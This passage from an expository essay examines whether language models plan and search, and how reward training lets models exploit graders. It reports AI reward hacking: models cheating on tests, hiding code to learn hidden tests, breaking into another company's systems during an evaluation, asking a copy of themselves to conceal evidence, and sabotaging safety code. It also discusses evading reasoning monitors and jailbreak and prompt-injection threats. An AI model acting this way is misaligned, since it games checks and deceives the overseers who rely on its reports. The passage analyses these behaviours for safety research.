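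Pochinkov and colleagues define a plan as information about later text that a decoder can recover. They concede that a powerful enough decoder might infer plans that the model doesn't have. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this definition. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although continuing that series takes no planning.

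Rhymes raise the same difficulty. If a line of verse ends in "fright", the activations at that word are likely to carry its sound, and a probe can use the sound to guess that the next line will end in "night", even if the model has not yet selected a word. As with the game-playing networks, the way to test for planning is to alter the activations.

### A rabbit, a habit and two ways to finish a couplet

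Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it a line of verse about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku normally ended its second line with "like a starving rabbit".

The researchers represented Haiku's activations as a long list of numbers called features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. At the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, so the line still made sense. Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

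Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave almost the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They count a feature as planning for a later word if it passes two tests. First, it directly raises the probability of that word. Second, suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output. They call it improvisation when a feature promotes the word but has an effect only just before the word appears.

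Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is good, but no feature passed both tests. One group of features responded to the sound at the end of the first line, and another to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Together they seem to have produced "habit" only when the model reached that word. A model can evidently write a rhyming couplet without picking the rhyme in advance.

The same model did plan on some programming problems. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached no verdict on the rest. One task required a program that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. When the model was about to write the comma after the name of the list, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later select the second item. When the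 researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the task.

They also tested the base model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In several of the failures it was still planning, but for the wrong token. So it seems that next-token training produced the planning and instruction tuning improved the choice of target. This fits Blondel and colleagues' theory, though 13 tasks and one small model are limited evidence.

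### Planning forward and backward

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two kinds of planning, both of which appear in Haiku's couplet. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". If the model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", then it is planning forward. It would be planning backward only if the representation of "Austin" also led it to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" can be predicted without knowing the capital.

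Their main test of backward planning uses the choice between "a" and "an". Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the expected answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over the more common "a", the model has to take the noun into account before writing it. This is about the smallest real case of the sum over futures, since the correct probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations that begin with it.

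Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Where "an" was correct, the two smallest still wrote "a", the middle two did better, and only the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. In a similar task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, yet wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

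Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the coming noun and were active before the article. Where a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where the correct article was "a", presumably because a model can produce "a" by default.

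The researchers boosted the noun features again while holding all other features fixed, to test whether the feature for "accountant" might make "an" more likely directly, by association. The benefit largely disappeared, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that seems less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of planning occurred.

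Couplets were harder. The largest model completed about 60% of 985 first lines with an exact rhyme. It typically showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the first line and copied its rhyme sound.

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each altered second line and checked whether the rest of the line suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. With the intervention still running, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the altered one, so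 the altered line did not suit the new rhyme any better.

There were a few hints that larger models can plan several tokens ahead. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active in the largest model slightly before it wrote a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while a model was continuing a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word. The researchers conclude that planning this far ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters.

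### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui used activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, to test larger open models on couplets. They copied activations from a run on a first line ending in "fear" into a run where the same line ended in "fright", then checked which word the model's second line rhymed with.

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the line break, in one layer, redirected 63% of the second lines to the new rhyme. The test used only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. Replacing the activations in every layer at once gave these results:

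| Model | New rhyme after a change at the first line's last word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The others relied on the last word of the first line, which remains available throughout. The Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study did the same, so the two studies agree about that family even though they used different methods.

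In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only the information these heads carried from the word to the break, 57% of the second lines took the new rhyme, nearly as many as when they replaced everything at the break in the best layer.

This shows that Gemma-3-27B prepares the sound of its rhyme before starting the line. But Ma and Rui measured only whether the last word rhymed, not whether the earlier words led up to it, so their result establishes forward planning but not backward planning.

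### Continuations that the model doesn't write

A search also requires alternatives. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for them in small models they had trained to find paths through a graph. Each prompt lists, in random order, the connections between numbered points, and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Every graph in this test contains two correct paths and a decoy that share no intermediate points.

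The researchers compressed the model's activations on the prompt into a short code and did the same for each path. They computed the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For problems the model solved, they compared the correct path it had not written with the decoy. On short paths, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, which the model got right only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

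So the model keeps some information about a solution it doesn't use, but it may not be comparing two plans. A network that marked every point from which the goal is reachable would produce a similar result, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change anything inside the model to see whether the unused path affected its choice.

In the same study, the amount of look-ahead depended on the task. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the activations on the prompt carried a lot of information about the next token, but only about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. On short paths, the activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

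The base version of Gemma-2-2B provides a clearer case of competing plans. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, which is given by the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues found features that promoted the "2" in this formula and others that promoted a minus sign from an incorrect formula. The model produced the incorrect formula, but when they suppressed the features for the minus sign, it produced the correct one.

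### False first steps

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) found that a network's first token often doesn't reflect the right range of continuations, as it would if the network came close to the ideal predictor. They showed two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 64 numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution and asked them to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 over 100 runs. Later numbers moved back towards the true mean, sometimes overshooting on the way.

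Their explanation is that text written by people, or numbers from a real random process, are slightly unfamiliar to a model, so it starts from general habits and corrects itself as its own output fills the context. In support, Llama's first number averaged 9.4 when it continued 64 numbers it had generated itself. But the effect is inconsistent. With a true mean of −30, Llama did slightly worse after its own numbers, and for Qwen no difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

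In another experiment, Yan and colleagues asked the models for the heights of a series of random people and used regressions to predict later numbers from earlier activations. The predictions were good only a short way ahead. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the series went on, until they explained nearly 80% of the variance for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this improvement as planning that grows stronger.

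That reading needs caution because each regression was fit to only 69 series, with thousands of activation values as inputs, which makes a good fit easy to obtain. The models also always output their most probable token, so a series could have settled into a predictable pattern even if the model had no plan. The biased first numbers are better evidence, and they suggest that these models compute the sum over futures imperfectly.

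### How far up the ladder

Language models represent later outcomes, which is rung 1 of the ladder, when the form of the text requires it. In ordinary prose, the signal fades quickly with distance. Probes that Ma and Rui trained on general text did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies.

Rung 2 requires that the representation affect the present choice. Haiku's rhyme, the articles in Qwen-3 and some of Gemma-2-2B's programs meet this condition, because changing the later word also changed the words before it. These results show that a next-token predictor can take account of more than the next token. But the same kind of model may plan on one task and improvise on another that looks just as demanding.

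Only a handful of examples provide evidence for rung 3, where a model represents incompatible alternatives and researchers can alter each one. The best are "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku and the two formulas in Gemma-2-2B.

None of these studies demonstrates rung 4, in which the model scores the alternatives and chooses by the scores. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", "habit" took over, but this would happen whether Haiku was comparing the merits of two lines or falling back on the next most likely word. As in the Sokoban network, there is no separate score to alter.

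A language model's choice of continuation may depend only on how probable each one is. Errors in those probabilities would matter less than errors in the values a planner assigns. If a predictor gives an odd reply a probability of one in a thousand when it should be one in ten thousand, sampling produces that reply ten times too often, but still rarely. A search that gave the same reply the highest value would choose it whenever it considered that reply.

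All these models are smaller or older than current frontier models. Haiku was a lightweight model in early 2025, and the largest open model tested had 70 billion parameters. Planning was more common in larger Qwen-3 models, and the transfer to the line break appeared only in the largest Gemma-3 model, so the absence of either behavior in smaller models is weak evidence that larger ones lack it.

How a model is trained may matter as much as its size. In next-token training, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the text that follows, but a model that learns from rewards on its own output has to continue from whatever it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training with rewards may therefore put more pressure on models to plan. Step 4 is reasonably well supported for the networks researchers have examined, but much less so for larger ones that learned extensively from rewards.

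## Search and graders added to language models

The experiments on look-ahead tested models that write an answer straight away. Since 2023, developers have relied more on training with rewards, taught models to reason in writing before they answer, and in some systems run search software around them. Any of these could supply the search that is missing according to step 4 of the argument. Whether it does depends on what the system searches through, what scores the options, and whether the system ends up optimizing for errors in the scores.

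### Reinforcement learning against a grader

To train a language model with rewards, developers have it write responses to a prompt and score them with a grader. The grader can be a reward model or a program that checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Any search takes place during training and covers only the responses the model writes.

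Training on human preferences often uses a second scorer, a value head. This is an extra output of the network that estimates how well a response will score, so that training can favour responses that beat the estimate. Reasoning training often has no such critic, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it measures each reward $r_i$ against the average of the group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

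$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task that is too hard for it. Seven fail the tests and score 0. The eighth scores 1 because it recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Subtracting the average reward of 0.125 from each score and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives the cheating program an advantage of 2.65 and each honest failure an advantage of −0.38. Training pushes the model towards cheating, because no other program earned a reward.

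After training, a model needs only its policy to write text. Developers normally deploy it without the value head or the grader, so it runs like an actor without its critic. It can't check which outputs the grader overrates, but it has already been trained to favour any such outputs that came up during training.

### The optimum under a penalty

Developers often penalise the model for moving away from the reference model. For a fixed prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the trained model gives response $y$, let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. Training then tries to maximise

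$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of it costs. One can find the best $p$ exactly, in steps that follow a proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). First, put everything under one logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

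The expression in the denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total $Z$ makes it one:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $p^*$ into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

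Now suppose one response exploits an error in the grader. The reference model would write it with probability $10^{-12}$, and its reward is 5 higher than that of every other response. The strength of the penalty decides what happens to it:

| $\beta$ | Increase in the exploit's odds, $e^{5/\beta}$ | Probability of the exploit at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.2 | 72 billion | 0.07 |
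| 0.15 | 300 trillion | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | all but about 1 in 5 billion |

The exploit is as likely as all other responses combined when $\beta = 5/\ln(10^{12})$, or about 0.18. Near that value, slightly lowering the penalty can take the exploit from a negligible share of the model's responses to nearly all of them.

The agent that samples whole futures by $\exp(U/T)$ follows the same formula, with utility $U$ in place of reward and temperature $T$ in place of $\beta$. It has no reference model, which is equivalent to giving every history the same reference probability. In the earlier example, fakes were limited only because real diamonds outnumbered them a million to one. A language model can limit an exploit much more strongly by giving it a very low reference probability, though a large enough $r/\beta$ overcomes any fixed probability above zero. According to *Exponential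 families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had these exponential solutions by 2007, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered them.

The two differ more in how they reach the distribution. The $\exp(U/T)$ agent takes every possible history into account, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model has written. In a billion sampled responses, an exploit with probability $10^{-12}$ has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. At $\beta = 0.1$ it would make up most of the optimal distribution, yet training would probably never find it. But if the model writes a cruder version of the exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader slightly overrates that too, training makes the crude version common and the full exploit likely enough to be sampled. Overrated neighbours can lead a tree search to a rare disaster in the same way.

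### Whether such a model is still a predictor

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that training with the penalty is closer to updating a belief than to maximising a reward. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about text and the reward as evidence, and $p^*$ is the result of updating the prior on that evidence. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scored response, or on several if they tie. Even with a perfect reward, this would ruin a language model, which is supposed to produce varied text. They add that methods that train towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well, so the target seems to matter more than the maximising.

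This gives the 2023 argument some support. At a moderate $\beta$, a model that matches $p^*$ samples from a reweighted version of its old distribution rather than searching for the highest-scoring output. But as the table shows, the reweighting can concentrate probability on one error almost as completely as maximising the score would. Korbak and colleagues also warn that reward models have adversarial examples, which language models trained against them can exploit.

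They also describe a target that limits this danger. If the only requirement is that the model never uses certain words, developers can aim for the reference model's distribution with the offending responses removed and the rest kept in proportion. If half of the reference model's responses pass, no response can become more than twice as likely as before. A bad response that passes gains no more than any other accepted response, because the test is only pass or fail. The same kind of limit protects a quantilizer.

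Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes training with $\beta = 0$, on the grounds that the penalty limits the exploration a model needs to find new ways of reasoning and can do harm when the reasoning is long. The model had to learn to answer quickly or stop early, which the reference model rarely did. With $\beta = 0$, any response with the top score is optimal, however unlikely it was before training. The remaining protection against a bad response that gets the top score is that training may never find it.

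### Whether written reasoning is search

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and can read them as it continues, so the text serves as a working memory that a single pass through the network lacks. The model can write down one option, then another, judge each, and return to an option it had dropped. If the process is what it appears to be, the model is proposing plans, scoring them with its own written judgments and choosing by the scores, all in readable text. That would be rung 4 of the ladder.

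Reasoning models do write text of this sort. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined a published mathematical solution by OpenAI's o1 and found that it often returned to the same points and repeated steps. It is harder to tell whether the answer depends on the alternatives in the text. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-in-a-row, a game in which players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a line.

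The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 pieces of reasoning from the 14 models whose full text was available. They used another language model, GPT-5, to turn each piece into a tree of the moves the player had considered, and checked a sample of its trees against trees made by people. On average, the models' longest lines ran between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Earlier researchers estimated 4 to 6 moves for human players, but they inferred this from the players' moves, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Looking further ahead made no difference to how often they won once the researchers had accounted for the number of first moves.

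Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move the model chose from the tree. One formula scored the position right after each candidate move and ignored everything later. Another scored the final position of each written line and passed those values back up the tree, assuming best play by both sides. The first formula predicted better for every model tested. On turns where only one of the two was right, the first was right 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

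They also cut passages out of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again from what was left:

| What the researchers removed | How often the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping the passages on the chosen move's immediate result | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
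| The same, but keeping the passages on later moves as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

The written reasoning therefore affects the move, but the deeper lines in it have little effect. This resembles the chess program that searched one move deep, except that the language model considers only the few moves it generates. An error in its evaluation of a position could determine its move, but it has few chances to make such an error because it evaluates few positions.

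The experiment doesn't quite establish that the model selects moves by score. Removing a rejected move should leave the choice unchanged if the model compares the options, because the highest-scoring move is still available, but the same should happen if the model had chosen its move from the start. Rewriting only the verdict on one rejected move would distinguish these two possibilities.

### Language models and KataGo on the same problems

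*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning with tree search on Go life-and-death problems, in which a player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. A promising move fails if the opponent has a good reply, so the player has to check replies. In one version the model picks from four moves, and in the other it has to find the move on the open board. The tree-search baselines were KataGo and a plain Monte Carlo tree search without a neural network, each limited to 200 simulations per problem. The table gives the share of correct first moves.

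| System | Easy, four options | Easy, open board | Medium, open board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 80% | 65% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 17% | 8% |
| Plain tree search | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 46% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so R1's 32% shows very little skill. On the open board, the language models did better than plain tree search, presumably because they have learned which moves are usually worth considering. Gemini beat KataGo on the easy problems but fell far behind on medium ones. It scored 19% on the hardest problems tested.

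The researchers also turned the reasoning into trees and measured how much of it concerned the correct move. KataGo settled on the right branch early and kept to it, while the language models spread their effort unevenly and often left the right move after a brief look. Bai and colleagues place current language models between blind and guided search. Their combined measure of search quality tracks accuracy much more closely than the amount of text does, but this is partly because models score higher on it when they consider the correct move early. For Gemini, they could analyse only the reasoning summaries that Google makes available.

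Both studies cover board games and tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. Their results are consistent with models considering real alternatives but not searching them systematically. Such a model puts only weak adversarial pressure on its own judgment. Considering more options would increase that pressure, and in Chen and colleagues' tournament, the models that considered more options also won more often.

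### Reasoning that doesn't appear in the text

A language model can also search inside its network instead of in written text. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on written-out searches for solutions to a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on shortened versions of these searches performed as well as one trained on the full text, which suggests it had learned to do some of the steps without writing them.

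Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, is designed to pass its activations through the same four layers many times before it produces a token. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favoured after each pass. The probability first spread over several answers and then concentrated on one. In 32% of cases the model later switched to a different answer, which improved accuracy by 34%. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. When the wrong options were unrelated to the question, exploration was 54% shorter.

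Huginn therefore holds competing answers at the same time and revises its choice between them. But it is choosing between answers it was given, which is different from comparing plans by their consequences. Each answer's standing was also measured by its probability, so this evidence doesn't show a separate score that could be wrong about an answer.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) trains models to look ahead. At chosen points, the model feeds its activations back into itself several times before it writes the next token. Training compares the results with the next several tokens of the correct text, so the model has to predict further ahead than one token. Its accuracy on full-sized Sudoku puzzles rose to 35.5%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary next-token training. A model given the same number of extra steps, but not trained to predict further ahead,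 also got 12.5%. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

This builds look-ahead into a model that still learns only from text. It doesn't give the model a value function, because the training target is the correct continuation rather than a high reward. Training such a model with rewards afterward would combine deliberate look-ahead with pressure from a grader, but none of these studies tests that combination.

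### Tree search around a language model

Software can also supply the search. In May 2023, *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* described a system that runs Monte Carlo tree search over steps of reasoning. The language model proposes the steps and also acts as the world model, predicting the situation each step leads to. The software can then build its answer by starting at the beginning and following the steps with the highest estimated reward.

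This is the planning agent of step 2, with a language model in place of MuZero's networks. If the scorer overrates a line of reasoning, the search returns to it for the same reason that the search in the worked tree returned to B2. Step 4 is false of the system as a whole, though it may be true of the language model inside it. Best-of-$n$ selection with a learned scorer also favours answers that the scorer overrates.

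Many such programs score an answer before it is finished, which lets errors build up. For a penalised reward, an ideal scorer would assign unfinished text a version of the soft value, $Q$, that weights each possible ending by its reference probability. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) explains that sampling each token in proportion to its reference probability times $e^{Q/\beta}$, with $Q$ computed after adding the token, then reproduces the optimum $p^*$.

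A real scorer only estimates $Q$. Suppose that at every token along one bad path it overrates the path by 0.1 compared with the alternatives. At $\beta = 0.1$, each error can make the next token on the path up to $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely. Over 20 tokens, the path can become up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely. The same paper studies backtracking, where the software deletes recent tokens and tries again, as a way to handle imperfect scorers.

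An exact checker leaves less to exploit. A program that verifies formal proofs rejects invalid proofs however many the model submits, although it doesn't check whether the theorem expresses what the user meant. Most tasks have no checker this strict. A set of software tests covers only some of a program's behaviour, and a model that can run commands may be able to read the tests.

### The developers' own graders as targets

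FAR.AI's essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, describes how the main system can exploit the helper systems that train or check it. This is a different source of adversarial inputs from the one in Step 5, where a language model's adversarial inputs come only from outside. This exploitation requires no user or intelligent adversary, because the optimisation process that trains the main system can select the adversarial inputs.

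FAR.AI's essay rates each plan by how able the main system is to exploit its helper and how much incentive it has to do so. The ratings are judgments, not measurements. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model gets a high overall risk rating because fooling the helper directly raises the reward. Plans in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone get the same rating. Imitation is rated low to medium, since the model is rewarded only for matching the data.

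Human corrections help if they arrive in time, but the main system may find new errors faster than people can fix them. A tool that only inspects the finished model is safer, because its results aren't used in training. But developers still optimize against the tool to some extent if they abandon runs that fail and keep adjusting until one passes.

Such exploitation is now common and is called reward hacking, which means that a model gets the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported giving a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then training it with rewards on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for AI safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated,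 but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

Nobody attacked this model, but the researchers did tell it about the cheats, so the experiment is better evidence of what follows from exploiting a grader than of how readily a model finds an exploit unaided. Learning to exploit a grader also does not always lead to broader misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned reward hacking undermined oversight more often than a version that had not, but a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment.

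Models can also exploit graders after training. In June 2026, METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

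| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. In August 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

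METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught a good deal of it, which suggests that the monitoring would catch worse. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, because a model penalised for admitting bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. In FAR.AI's terms, this keeps the monitor as a tool for inspection rather than another grader. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might only have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported attempts by the current model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

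### Exploited graders and search inside the network

These cases contradict step 5 for models trained with rewards. Training selects outputs that the grader misjudges, and the deployed model can then attack new graders even without a hostile user. The step is more plausible for models trained only by imitation, because they have no reward to exploit.

The cases provide less evidence about step 4. The errors were in developers' or evaluators' graders, whereas the 2023 argument was about an agent that exploits errors in its own value function. GPT-5.6 Sol may cheat out of habit, because training rewarded cheating. It may have learned to pursue high scores wherever it finds them, which would make it a grader optimiser in Turner's sense. Or it may compare honest and dishonest methods each time and pick the one it expects to score best. All three would produce the same log of the model opening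 a hidden test suite.

Evaluators could narrow down where the search happens by planting a kind of flaw the model never saw in training, then comparing runs with and without written reasoning. If the model finds the flaw only when it can write, it is probably searching in the text, where a monitor can read it. If it finds the flaw just as often without writing, the search is more likely to be inside the network. METR's tasks may well have contained unfamiliar flaws, but only OpenAI knows which flaws its training had already rewarded the model for finding.

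## Which safety properties must hold against adversarial users

A model that exploits its graders has to be safe against its own search, whoever is using it. According to the first half of step 6 of the argument, models that don't search for their own failures need worst-case robustness only for the properties that outsiders can attack, and average-case robustness is enough for the rest. Which kind of robustness a property needs therefore depends on who selects the inputs.

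### Who selects the inputs

Most people who write to a chatbot want ordinary help and don't look for places where the model fails, so their questions are a sample from some typical distribution. They need honest and accurate answers, and some care if they are ill or upset.

Some users want help that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. An input that gets the model to comply is a jailbreak. These users may also want confidential material, such as another customer's records. They can type whatever they like, try again after a refusal and keep the wording that works.

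In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The model has to obey its principal (the person or organisation it works for) and treat the rest of what it reads as information. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), jailbreaks usually aim at harmful content that could hurt anyone, while injections aim to harm particular users, for example by sending out their private data or deleting their files.

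The system's own optimisation can select inputs too, as when a model looks for a hole in its grader.

| Who selects the inputs | Properties at stake | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary use) | Honesty, accuracy, care | Average-case, with a tolerable rate that depends on how bad a failure is and how many people use the model |
| A user who wants harmful help | Refusing dangerous help, keeping confidences | Worst-case, over anything the user can send |
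| A third party who plants instructions | Obeying the right principal, protecting the user's data | Worst-case, over anything the third party can put in front of the model |
| The system's own optimisation | Staying within the task, reporting results honestly | Worst-case, over anything its search can reach |

A property can move to a different row when circumstances change. For example, a shopping assistant that summarises typical product pages fairly needs only average-case honesty until sellers start writing pages to influence it. But a property doesn't belong in the worst-case rows just because someone might attack it. A user who spends an evening getting a chatbot to swear harms nobody. Worst-case reliability is worth the effort when a single successful attack can do serious damage.

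### One failure in a million

If a model fails on one input in a million, a million ordinary questions will produce about one failure, but someone who has found an input that fails can cause a failure every time by reusing it.

An attacker who fails can keep trying, and can use a program to make 10,000 attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% after 100 attempts, 9.5% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000. This is the same formula that gave the odds of a random search drawing a rare disaster.

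Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a refused request may achieve nothing, which helps the defender. But an attacker who learns from refusals does better than the formula predicts. If the first attempt has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of success and each later attempt is 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, the chance of at least one success passes 63% on the 73rd attempt.

A working attack is also reusable, because every copy of a model has the same parameters. The most useful attacks are universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI compares them to a "reusable key" and counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. If an expert needs seven hours to find such an attack and people then use it 10,000 times, that is about two and a half seconds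 of expert work per use.

Having all users share the same parameters also helps the defender. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can block a known attack for all users at once, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

### The defence of the 2023 view

These figures describe what attackers can achieve. The 2023 answer was that a model without a search won't seek out its own failures, which can be true even if attackers can make the model misbehave. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, the harmful text appears in that person's conversation, and the model doesn't repeat the jailbreak in other people's conversations. The text may still hurt people elsewhere, but users who weren't attacking the model are mostly unaffected.

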